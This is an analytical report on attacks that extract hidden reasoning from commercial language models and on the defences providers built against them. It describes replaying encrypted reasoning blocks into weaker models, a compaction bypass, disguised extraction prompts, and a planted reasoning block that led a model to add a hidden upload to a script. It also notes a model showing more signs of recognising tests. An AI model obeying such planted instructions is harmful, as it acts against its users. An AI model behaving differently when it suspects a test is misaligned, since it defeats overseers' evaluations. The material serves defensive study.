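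A provider would have trouble noticing this kind of extraction. The original session was ordinary work by an honest customer, and the person decoding the block never contacts the strong model. The decoding appears only as a series of requests to a cheap model, each containing a block from another customer's account. The server could recognise such a block if the provider recorded the account in it, but the providers apparently either didn't record it or didn't act on it.

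Foreign blocks can also carry instructions. In one test, the researchers got a small OpenAI model to reason about backing up every presentation to an outside server, then placed the resulting block in a conversation with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked for a script to add a closing slide, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one that also uploaded the presentation. Someone who continues a published session could therefore run instructions that neither they nor a text filter can read.

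The researchers told the companies about the attacks before publishing, and afterwards could no longer carry them out. However, Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA* reports Panfilov's view that some traces could still be extracted, and that removing the risk entirely would require redesigning the APIs. An Anthropic spokesman called the company's measures short-term, and stressed that the researchers had not obtained encryption keys or accessed its infrastructure.

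### The campaign against OpenAI in July 2026

Someone was already using the flaw while the researchers were studying it. OpenAI announced on 30 September that it had broken up a coordinated campaign to extract protected reasoning from its models. In one method, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out.

The earliest activity dates from 1 July and was small. Some of it may have been research, since Panfilov and colleagues were running their tests at about that time. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 requests matching an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, investigators then linked similar prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI had stopped the operation by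 28 July.

The two-day peak works out at

$$\frac{16{,}000}{4{,}000} = 4$$

requests per user, or two a day, which is too few for a limit on each account to catch. The content of the requests was a better signal than in the February campaigns against Claude, because few customers have an honest reason to ask a model to decrypt reasoning from another conversation. A check that recognised this kind of request could in principle have caught the first one. OpenAI has not published how many it missed.

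It is also unclear how much the operators obtained. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI described the requests as attempts that were "not necessarily successful", and gave neither a success rate nor the names of the models involved. The operators may have obtained very few traces, but if every request at the peak had worked, they would have had 16,000, more than the 10,000 replies Jiang used to train a student model.

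OpenAI could not tell whether all the operators belonged to one group, but it attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot AI. It didn't say how many of the 15,000 users were in that cluster. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the link and declined to give more details "for security reasons". Anthropic's similar accusation against Moonshot makes the attribution more plausible, but it concerns different traffic.

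Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* suggests that Moonshot may have used the material to develop its Kimi K3 model. The dates make this unlikely for most of the material. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the activity peaked, so only the small amount of early activity could have contributed to that version, and training usually ends some time before release. The same reasoning doesn't apply to later versions. In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation.

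OpenAI stressed that the operators "did not break our encryption", get into a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. This is probably accurate, but the encryption offered little protection here. The operators didn't need to recover the text without the key, because OpenAI's server had the key and used it to decrypt any valid block it received, whoever sent it.

OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, tightened sign-up, and strengthened the separation of hidden reasoning between users, workspaces, organisations and model families. It also stopped users from replaying one another's encrypted blocks, and added checks on what its models write. Tom's Hardware reports that the versions of the models that partner companies host didn't yet have all the same protections.

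### The same reasoning in a different container

Fixing reasoning blocks doesn't protect reasoning that has moved into another kind of encrypted item. OpenAI's API had such an item, produced by a feature called compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a long agent session would eventually exceed that limit. According to OpenAI's documentation, when the conversation reaches a set length, a model compresses it into a much shorter item, and the server drops older material before continuing. The user's software includes this item in later requests but can't read it, just as it can't read reasoning blocks.

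Xint, a company that looks for software vulnerabilities, found in August 2026 that compaction could be used to get around the new restrictions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's August repairs stopped users from replaying reasoning into other models. The repairs didn't cover compaction, which ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could still read its own reasoning and compress it into a new item. Xint passed that item to the older models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which repeated the contents. The method worked at every reasoning-effort setting Xint tried.

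Each step was permitted by itself. A model may read its own reasoning, and a user may continue a compacted conversation with another model. The rule against moving reasoning between models applied to the reasoning block but not to the compacted item made from it. To close this kind of gap, a provider has to restrict anything derived from hidden reasoning as it restricts the reasoning itself. This is hard because a model's summary of a conversation can draw on any part of it.

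OpenAI confirmed the problem, paid Xint $6,000 and deployed a fix on 23 October, at least seven weeks after Xint found the flaw. Xint published its findings three days later, and nobody has publicly described how the fix works. Xint argues that copiers could have used the flaw to distill OpenAI's best models at scale, but it didn't train a student model on what it extracted. There is no public evidence that anyone else used the method.

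### Tying a block to its origin

Green's advice in May was that nobody should be able to replay a block across sessions or accounts. The standard way to achieve this is to put the origin into the associated data:

$$a = (\text{organisation}, \text{conversation}, \text{model})$$

When a block comes back, the server takes these three values from the new request and checks the tag against them. If the server issued the block to organisation 12 in conversation 80 with Opus 4.8, and the block comes back in conversation 81 with Haiku 4.5, the tag doesn't match and the server doesn't decrypt the block. Recording the model's name in the block offers no protection unless the server makes this comparison.

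Each part of the origin blocks a different route and costs users something:

| The block works only in the same | What this prevents | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Decoding other people's published logs | Continuing a session that an outsider has shared, with its reasoning intact |
| Conversation | Moving a block to a new conversation | Freely copying, branching or shortening a conversation |
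| Model | Using a weaker model as the decoder | Switching to a cheaper model halfway through a task |

The last of these matters a lot to people who run agents. A programmer might have a strong model plan a repair and a cheap one carry it out. If the cheap model can't use the strong one's reasoning, it receives the messages and tool results but not the reasons for the plan, so it may repeat work or try an idea the strong model had already rejected. Providers also sometimes switch models automatically, and would lose the reasoning in the same way.

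Tying blocks to a user or an organisation is cheap and requires no storage on the server. Panfilov and colleagues recommend it first. Conversations are more difficult, because people legitimately go back to an earlier point and try something else, or remove old turns to save space. The researchers propose linking each block to the one before it. In slightly simplified notation, the associated data of block $k+1$ would contain

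$$h_{k+1} = H\big(u \,\|\, s \,\|\, H(r_k \,\|\, q_2) \,\|\, q_1\big)$$

where $u$ identifies the user, $s$ the session and $r_k$ the reasoning in block $k$, the sign $\|$ joins pieces of text together, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are extra values called salts. $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes at all. A block taken out of its conversation no longer has the right predecessor, so the server can reject it.

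A strict chain would break whenever someone shortened a conversation. If a user dropped block 2 from a chain of four, for example, block 3 would lose its predecessor. The researchers therefore suggest checking only that the surviving blocks are in the right order, and having the provider store a single short code computed from all of them. Two branches of a conversation could share the chain up to the point where they split. The chain makes extraction harder because a single block is no longer enough, but an attacker could still extract reasoning by sending back an entire old conversation in its original order with a request added at the end.

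Blocks already public need a separate remedy, because the provider issued them without any of this information. The provider can retire the old key and refuse everything encrypted with it. That would make the blocks in those 6,708 sessions permanently unreadable, but it would also break paused sessions that customers still want to resume. Panfilov and colleagues propose a transition period in which customers can prove that a session is theirs and exchange its old blocks for new ones.

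Providers could also keep the reasoning on their servers and give users only a random reference number. Users would have no block to copy, but providers would have to store every trace, even for customers who want nothing retained. Or providers could delete the reasoning after each turn, as some models allow, and have the model continue without it.

As long as the model needs its earlier reasoning, the server has to decrypt it and include it in the model's input. A copier can then ask the model to repeat that reasoning. Tying the encrypted block to its original model and conversation doesn't prevent this, because the copier can make the request there. The provider has to rely on training the model to refuse and on checking requests and replies.

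## The checks on requests and replies to Claude and GPT models

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic described how it now tries to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning. It limits which accounts and models can reuse the reasoning, runs classifiers that look for extraction attempts, and caps, charges or bans accounts that keep trying. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, distillers now get 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, and the system's false positive rate is below 0.1%. OpenAI has added similar defences, including one that can stop a reply the user has already begun to receive.

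### One request through Anthropic's defences

Suppose a copier asks Claude Opus 5.5 to repair a program, gets back the corrected code and an encrypted block, and wants the reasoning inside the block. In July, the copier could have sent such a block to a weaker Claude model and asked for its contents, because the server decrypted any valid block for any account.

KultureGeek, a French technology site, reports three new limits. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read reasoning from recent ones, so copiers can't use them to decode it. Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only for the organisation whose request produced it, so others can't use reasoning taken from published logs. With Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, API accounts opened since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation. Without that rule, a copier could keep the reasoning in place and rewrite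 the text around it until the model repeated it. Anthropic presumably exempted older accounts to avoid breaking their owners' existing software, but the exemption would make those accounts more useful to copiers than new ones.

The copier can still ask for Opus 5.5's earlier reasoning in the original conversation, where the model can read it. A blunt request would probably fail, so the copier disguises it. KultureGeek mentions two disguises that Anthropic says it has blocked: asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, and asking Claude to reproduce it between tags. Anthropic trained its classifiers to recognise requests like these, had teams inside and outside the company try to get past the classifiers, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

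Reports differ on whether Anthropic uses two classifiers or one. KultureGeek describes two classifiers and later a single two-stage classifier, while The Tribune describes only the two-stage version. Both are probably describing two classifiers that run one after the other as a single system. Anthropic built its latest defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules) that way. Anthropic says a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic using Claude's internal activations, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful classifier. The system adds about 1% to the compute used. The distillation checks may use different components.

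Two stages can also make a system more accurate. Suppose the first stage, a probe, passes on 95% of extraction attempts and 5% of honest requests. The second stage, a classifier that takes more compute, then flags 95% of the attempts it receives and 2% of the honest requests. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of attempts, and wrongly flag 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, of honest requests. The classifier has to process only about one request in twenty. But it never receives the attempts that the probe missed, so a copier only has to learn to evade the probe.

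Anthropic runs the classifier on Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, and plans to add it to any future model strong enough to attract distillers. Opus 4.8, one of the models whose reasoning Panfilov and colleagues recovered in July, isn't on that list. Anthropic says the system is roughly as robust as the one that keeps Claude from helping to build biological weapons, but that comparison doesn't show what share of attempts the system catches. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic also concedes that it hasn't yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new defences.

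### How much one flag proves

A false positive rate below 0.1% doesn't justify banning everyone who sets off the classifier, because real attempts may be rarer still.

Imagine a million requests, 100 of which are extraction attempts. Assume that the classifier catches 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The 0.1% is the upper limit that Anthropic gives, and the other numbers are invented. The classifier then flags 90 attempts and about 1,000 honest requests, so the chance that a flagged request really is an attempt is

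$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.001 \times 999{,}900} \approx 8\%$$

About eleven flags in twelve fall on honest customers. The result depends heavily on how common attempts are:

| Attempts per million requests | Attempts flagged | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

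The same classifier's flags are therefore much more likely to be right during a large copying campaign than when few people are trying to copy the model. If the defences drive copiers away, a larger share of the remaining flags will be wrong.

Counting flags per account helps a lot. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and that the copier makes the 100 attempts from ten of those accounts, ten from each. By chance, about 950 honest accounts will get at least one flag and 46 will get two or more, but only one or two will get three or more. The copier's accounts will get about nine flags each. A rule that bans accounts at three flags would catch all ten of them, but it would also ban one or two honest customers.

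The copier can get around this rule by using 100 accounts and making one attempt from each, so that hardly any of them would reach three flags. The provider then has to pool the flags of accounts that seem to belong together. If it groups them correctly, the copier's 100 accounts have about 100 flags in total, compared with about ten for 100 honest accounts.

These calculations assume that false alarms occur at random, but in practice they probably cluster. For example, a language-learning app might ask Claude to explain its earlier reasoning in Spanish and set off the classifier every time. Three flags from that app would be little stronger evidence than one. Before banning an account, the provider needs to know whether different kinds of request led to the flags, and what else the account does.

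Semafor reports that OpenAI uses machine learning and human review to find users who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Honest customers do some of these things too, so the reviewers' judgement matters.

### Charges, caps and bans

If blocked requests are free, someone trying to copy a model can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic does this where it estimates the filter's error rate to be below 0.1%.

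Let $c$ be the price of an attempt, blocked or not, and $s$ the share of attempts that get through. On average, a successful extraction then costs

$$\frac{c}{s}$$

If blocked requests are charged at the full price $c$ and one attempt in ten gets through, each success costs a copier $10c$ on average, compared with $c$ if blocked requests are free. An honest customer who loses one request in a thousand pays about 0.1% more for the same number of answers. Both increases are probably smaller in practice, because Claude writes no reply to a blocked request and there may be less to charge for. Charging for blocked requests won't deter a copier who pays with a stolen card.

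Usage caps force a copier to run more accounts. A cap of 100 exchanges a day per account, for example, would have forced Alibaba to spread its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day over about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. The same cap would not have stopped the customer requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude, because each account sent too few to reach it.

Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. At Alibaba's peak rate, a copier could still have 250,000 exchanges in two hours, nearly five times the number of examples that Stanford used to train Alpaca. Even if the classifiers blocked 90% of them, 25,000 would get through before the ban. A new campaign might take longer to reach the peak rate.

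OpenAI also bans accounts. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI has acted every week this year against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in unauthorised distillation, and that the numbers have risen markedly since the summer. OpenAI also shares signs of attacks with other providers. The number of bans is a poor measure of success because proxy operators replace the accounts they lose.

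### Stopping a reply that has already started

A check on requests will miss an attempt that looks innocent, so OpenAI also checks what its models write. After the July campaign, OpenAI added checks that detect and hold streamed output that might expose reasoning, according to Tom's Hardware.

Streaming means sending each piece of a reply as soon as the model produces it. Users like this because they can start reading right away, but it means a check has to judge a reply before it is complete. A reply may begin with corrected code and move on to the model's hidden reasoning 300 tokens later, and the server can't take back tokens it has already sent.

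The server can give the check a head start by always keeping the latest tokens back for a moment. Suppose the model writes $v$ tokens per second, the server keeps back $b$ tokens, and the check has to read $m$ tokens of leaked reasoning before it recognises the leak. The reader waits $b/v$ seconds longer for the first word, and the number of leaked tokens that reach the copier is

$$\max(0,\; m - b)$$

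With a speed of 50 tokens per second and a check that needs 200 tokens, both invented, the trade-off looks like this:

| Tokens kept back | Extra wait for the first word | Leaked tokens sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 200 |
| 50 | 1 second | 150 |
| 200 | 4 seconds | 0 |

A copier who asked for a different 200 tokens of a 6,000-token trace each time could collect the whole trace in 30 requests, if nobody noticed the pattern.

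The check also has to recognise hidden reasoning in a reply. The server has the original reasoning, so it could look for passages that appear in both. That would catch a word-for-word copy but miss a translation or a close paraphrase. It could also flag legitimate replies, because a model that repairs a program often drafts the new code in its reasoning and then gives the user the same code, so the two can share hundreds of words. A classifier trained on examples of leaks might handle both cases better, though nobody outside OpenAI can currently check how well OpenAI's version works.

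Reasoning can also leak through an agent's tool calls. A copier could ask a model to save its notes to a file, and the model might put its reasoning into the command that writes the file. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes how OpenAI's classifiers now scan the arguments of tool calls (the text that the model passes to a tool) before OpenAI returns them. Streaming is less of a problem here because software usually can't run half a command. It has to wait for the whole call anyway, so the classifiers can scan everything first without adding much delay.

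### What fell by 90 to 99%

Anthropic's main figure is the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude. If they extracted $T_0$ tokens in a given period before the new defences and $T_1$ in an equal period afterwards, the fall is

$$1 - \frac{T_1}{T_0}$$

Suppose copiers had been collecting 3 million reasoning traces a day, roughly Alibaba's peak daily number of exchanges. A tenfold reduction (90%) would still leave them 300,000 a day, and a hundredfold reduction (99%) would leave 30,000. Jiang's student model learned from 10,000 replies in total, so the remaining traces could still be useful, though collecting them would take longer and cost more.

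The measurement comes from Anthropic's own platform, and no independent auditor has confirmed it. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, and the new defences give copiers a reason to disguise it better. In a hypothetical case, copiers extract 1,000 units of reasoning before the change, of which Anthropic notices 800, and 200 units afterwards, of which it notices 20. The measured fall is 97.5%, but the real fall is 80%. The actual error could be small, but a count of detected extraction can't show how large it is.

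The false positive rate is easier to believe, because nearly all of a provider's traffic is legitimate. If a filter flags fewer than one request in a thousand overall, it can't be wrongly flagging many more than one legitimate request in a thousand. But the rate is an average, so the language-learning app could have most of its requests blocked without noticeably changing it.

Cutting extracted reasoning by 90% also doesn't mean that copies improve 90% less. If the findings of Javaheri and colleagues hold, a copier who can afford reinforcement learning may do about as well with what the API still returns.

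Copiers can also switch to another company's model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report by the technology publication The Information, whose sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Sources cited in the coverage said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies towards OpenAI, whose API defences they considered looser. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has published server logs or training data that would confirm the story. It is plausible, though, because OpenAI later recovered reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards, in 54.0% of attempts in its own tests. If the story is true, copiers have replaced some of the reasoning they no longer take from Claude with reasoning from GPT, which would still count as a success in Anthropic's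 figure.

Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long its protections will work against new techniques. The figures Anthropic published on 12 October covered only the first weeks of some of these measures.

### What honest customers pay

A wrongly blocked question is a small annoyance for a chatbot user, but an agent sends many more requests, and one block can interrupt hours of work. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, an agent has a 4% chance of at least one in 40 requests and a 63% chance in 1,000. Anthropic's real rate may be well below its limit of 0.1%, which would reduce both figures.

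A false alarm can stop an agent partway through a task. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it warned that its safeguards against hacking might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that people using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex might be able to review a flagged action, but that a task running through the API would stop. If an agent were working overnight through the API, nobody would be there to restart it. These safeguards are separate from the checks on distillation, but a distillation check that wrongly blocked a request in the middle of a task could cause the same problem.

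The limits on moving reasoning also affect people who never set off a classifier, such as those whose agent software shortens long conversations. Clubic reports that several developers had to change their integrations to fit Anthropic's new rules. By contrast, if a customer changes an earlier message, OpenAI's API discards any later reasoning that depended on it, according to IT之家. The software keeps running, but the model may have to reconstruct the reasons for its current plan.

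O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all. Users pay for those tokens, and he argues that the first sign an agent has gone wrong often appears in its reasoning, so hiding it lets a bad process run longer. He admits that reasoning isn't always reliable. His objection is hard to answer with better classifiers, because even a check that worked perfectly would hide the reasoning from honest customers as well as copiers.

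The blocks also cost Anthropic some revenue. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. But customers may find the new charges harder to accept than the blocks, because they might have to pay for some wrongly blocked requests without getting an answer.

Anthropic could avoid most of these wrongful accusations by waiting until an account has several flags. In the example with 10,000 accounts, about 95% of the honest accounts that got any flag got only one. The drawback is that a copier could then make an attempt or two from every new account without consequence, which matters when proxy operators open accounts by the thousand.

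## Testing GPT-6.2 Astra for leaks of its reasoning

A developer can count every extraction attempt in a staged test because it makes them itself, whereas in live traffic it can count only those it notices. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI published results from a test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had generated while answering an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

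### How an adaptive test works

OpenAI's test used an adaptive attacker, a language model that reads each reply and changes its approach after a failure. The simplest test is to send every model the same list of attack prompts, but the list stops being useful once developers train their models to refuse those prompts.

In the earlier example of a model repairing a program, the tester asks the target model for the repair and keeps a copy of its hidden reasoning. The attacker then continues the conversation. If a direct request for the reasoning fails, the attacker might ask for a translation, then for a bug report that quotes every idea the target considered, then for a file of working notes. A grader compares each reply with the stored reasoning, and the attempt ends when the attacker succeeds or runs out of tries.

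IT之家 reports that OpenAI's test was black-box, meaning the attackers saw only what a customer would see, and that the results combine attacks by six models. OpenAI has built at least one strong attacker model, GPT-Red. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes how GPT-Red learned by attacking other models over many rounds while they learned to defend themselves. When it found a new attack, it tested variations to see which worked best. GPT-Red trained mostly on prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read), and it may not have been one of the six.

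Research by the technology company Cisco shows how much persistence can help an attacker. Cisco tried to get 15 commercial models to break their safety rules, using single prompts and then longer conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose about ninefold in the conversations, to nearly 25%, and the rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite held up better in conversations than against single prompts, so no fixed factor converts one rate into the other. Cisco didn't test for leaks of hidden reasoning, but its results suggest that a rate of 0.2% against persistent attackers is a much better result than 0.2% against single prompts.

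According to IT之家, OpenAI used adversarial training to teach GPT-6.2 Astra to recognise and refuse extraction requests. If those requests came from the six attackers used in the test, or from similar ones, the result is less impressive. The test would then have mainly measured resistance to the kinds of attack used in training, and a copier with a different approach might do better.

### What the rates measure

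IT之家 and Asianet Newsable also report results for a variant in which the attackers tried to extract reasoning from the current request. A copier using this approach would set a problem and try to get the model to reveal its thinking in the same reply.

| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | 270-fold |
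| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | 25-fold |

A copier can choose either route, so 0.9% is the more relevant figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, though 0.2% made the headlines. Part of the difference may come from safeguards that protect only earlier reasoning. For example, discarding reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message does not protect the model's reasoning about a problem the customer has just sent.

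Neither outlet gives the number of attempts or says what counted as a success. A rate as small as 0.2% takes many attempts to measure precisely. If two attempts in 1,000 succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.7%. If 20 in 10,000 succeeded, the range would be 0.12% to 0.31%.

The definition of success could matter much more. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts the attackers recover the complete reasoning twice, only a long passage of it 50 times and only a correct outline 300 times. The success rate is 0.2% if only complete copies count, 5.2% if long passages also count and 35.2% if outlines do too. Javaheri and colleagues argued that a defence probably fails if a copier can reconstruct the reasoning approximately. By that standard, a test that counts only near-exact copies would miss many useful leaks. But if OpenAI counted any recognisable fragment, 0.2% is a very strong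 result.

The average also pools six attackers that may differ a lot. If all six made the same number of attempts, five could have failed every time while the sixth succeeded in 1.2% of its attempts, and a serious copier would use the sixth. The average could also hide a setting in which GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to attack. In Cisco's tests, switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of long attacks by more than 40 percentage points.

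OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards together, so the two rates don't show which change helped. For example, if the model's trained refusals let 5% of attempts through and the classifiers missed 4% of those, the leak rate would be 0.2% with the classifiers and 5% without them. That difference would matter for copies of the model on other companies' servers, since Tom's Hardware reported in September that OpenAI still had to bring those up to the same level of protection. Testing the new model with the old safeguards, and the old model with the new ones, would separate the two effects.

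An extraction test should be paired with a test on honest requests, because a system that blocked everything would score a perfect 0% on extraction but lose its customers.

### What 0.2% means after thousands of attempts

Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.002$, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success in about 350 attempts. The last row of the table uses the number of extraction requests that OpenAI counted on two days in July 2026.

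| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.2% | Expected successes at 0.2% | Expected successes at 54.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0.2 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 2 | 540 |
| 16,000 | Almost certain | 32 | 8,640 |

So a 0.2% success rate won't stop someone who needs a single trace, such as the reasoning behind one valuable answer, but it makes collecting the thousands of traces needed for training data drastically harder. The table uses only the number of July requests, because those requests targeted other models and may not have worked. It also counts each request as one attempt. If an attempt in OpenAI's test was a conversation of 20 requests, 16,000 requests would be only 800 attempts and would yield one or two traces.

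The cost of each trace includes the failed attempts needed to get it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. An attempt with 10,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens (assumed figures) would cost 28 cents on the new model and 35 cents on the old one. At one success in 500 attempts, each trace costs $140, compared with 65 cents before. Collecting 10,000 traces, the number of replies Jiang's student model learned from, would take 5 million attempts and cost $1.4 million.

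Most failures would probably be cheaper than that. If the model refuses in 200 tokens, and the copier pays the reduced rate of 40 cents per million tokens for input that repeats an earlier request, a failure costs about 1.2 cents and a trace about $6. The whole set would cost around $62,000, which a company that trains large models can easily afford. Making 5 million attempts unnoticed is harder. At the July peak of 8,000 requests a day, the attempts would take 625 days even if each needed only one request.

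This assumes that attempts are independent, which they may well not be. Suppose that one wording in 500 always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 0.2%, but an attacker who tries wordings at random finds the one that works after about 500 attempts and can then reuse it. Of 16,000 attempts, about 15,500 would succeed instead of 32. The average would also be 0.2% if the model always leaked its reasoning on one problem in 500 and never on the others, but then repeated attempts on any of those other problems would always fail.

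If OpenAI's attackers had found a wording that always worked and reused it on other problems, the average would have been well above 0.2%. The first possibility is therefore less likely, unless each attacker started afresh on every problem. In real use, a wording that worked thousands of times would also give OpenAI a pattern to look for, and OpenAI could then block the wording or ban the accounts using it.

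Attackers who only write prompts may also miss flaws in the API's design. The compaction attack described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* combined two permitted features, and an attacker who never used compaction would not have found it.

### What exact reasoning adds to a copy

Keeping reasoning private is worthwhile only if a copier gains from having it. OpenAI's internal study, described in the first section, tried to measure that gain for hacking skills by comparing students trained on the teacher's visible output with students that also had the exact reasoning traces. O'Shei writes that the training material came from coding and defensive security work. OpenAI is concerned that a student trained on such harmless tasks can learn skills that also help with attacks. A filter that removed only dangerous replies would therefore miss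 most of this material.

Students with exact traces generally did better at first, but accounts differ on what happened after reinforcement learning. O'Shei says that these students were still ahead. Asianet Newsable says that their advantage persisted at higher inference budgets, when students could do more computation on each problem. OKDIARIO limited the advantage to the highest budget. The three accounts are compatible if O'Shei left out the budget condition.

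One possible explanation is that a student trained on exact traces learns to think at length, which helps only when it has room to do so. A student trained on summaries may learn to reach an answer sooner. If so, the advantage at the highest budget still matters, because someone planning a serious attack would probably pay for the extra computation.

IT之家, Asianet Newsable and O'Shei report that students with traces generally did better, but none of them gives benchmark scores. The size of the advantage is therefore unknown, as is how much the students learned from the visible output alone. Suppose the pretrained student solves 10% of the benchmark problems, and training with exact traces raises that to 45%. If training on visible output alone raises it to 40%, hiding the traces prevents only 5 of the 35 points of improvement. If training on visible output raises it only to 15%, hiding the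 traces prevents 30 of those points. Both outcomes are consistent with the reported results.

The comparison after reinforcement learning needs one more student that gets the same reinforcement learning but never sees the teacher's output. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the final skill came from the teacher and how much came from practice. The reported results do support the narrower conclusion that, for most budgets, a copier who added reinforcement learning lost nothing by having only the visible output. OpenAI has good reason to stress the value of what it hides, so a finding that partly undercuts that message is easier to believe.

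### System cards and launch decisions

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, highlights seven points about the launch. One is that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. None concerns distillation or the extraction of reasoning. The robustness chapter in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection and jailbreaks, including jailbreaks spread over several turns.

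Yet the attackers recovered this model's reasoning in 54.0% of attempts. Jailbreak tests usually involve harmful requests, and a request to translate earlier notes about a date parser contains nothing harmful to refuse. A model can evidently get better at refusing harmful requests while remaining poor at refusing requests that would reveal its reasoning.

The GPT-6.2 models also support this conclusion. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the new card as saying that OpenAI saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted the models' refusals in response. The card also says that OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, some of the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% may not carry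 over to real use. There is no direct evidence that this happened in the extraction test, and it wouldn't affect separate classifiers.

OpenAI's rules for launching models set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) assesses three categories of these capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of the three covers how easily someone can extract a model's reasoning. The reports on the extraction test mention no rate that GPT-6.2 Astra had to reach before release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale with the safeguards that scored 54.0%, although OpenAI may not have run the test by then.

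A launch condition would need a maximum success rate, a definition of success and enough attempts to show that the model stays within that rate. For example, to rule out a success rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts with no successes.

The published figures aren't enough to rank Claude, Gemini and GPT models by how well they protect their reasoning. Anthropic's estimated fall of 90% to 99% is in the amount of reasoning that real users extracted from Claude, and can't be converted into a success rate per attempt. Panfilov and colleagues tested all three companies' models from outside, but they did so in July with replayed blocks, and the companies have changed their systems since.

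OpenAI measured these rates itself. The outside evaluators thezvi names for GPT-6.2 Astra include SecureBio and Sequitur Research for biology, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Irregular for cybersecurity. Outsiders would need OpenAI's help to repeat the extraction test properly. They could attack the model through the API, but OpenAI might ban their accounts, and they couldn't compare what they recovered with the original reasoning. OpenAI could solve both problems by approving the accounts and letting the outsiders see the stored reasoning after each attempt.

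## Changing replies so that they teach a copy less

Even if a provider hid its model's reasoning completely, a copier could still train on the replies. Some researchers therefore want to use antidistillation methods, which change the replies so that a student model learns less from them but people find them just as useful. Watermarks help a developer recognise its model's text later, but they don't reduce what a student learns.

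### Choosing tokens that would harm a student

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that much of the later work uses for comparison. The teacher still mostly produces tokens to which it assigns high probability, but the provider raises the probability of tokens that would most harm the performance of a student trained on them.

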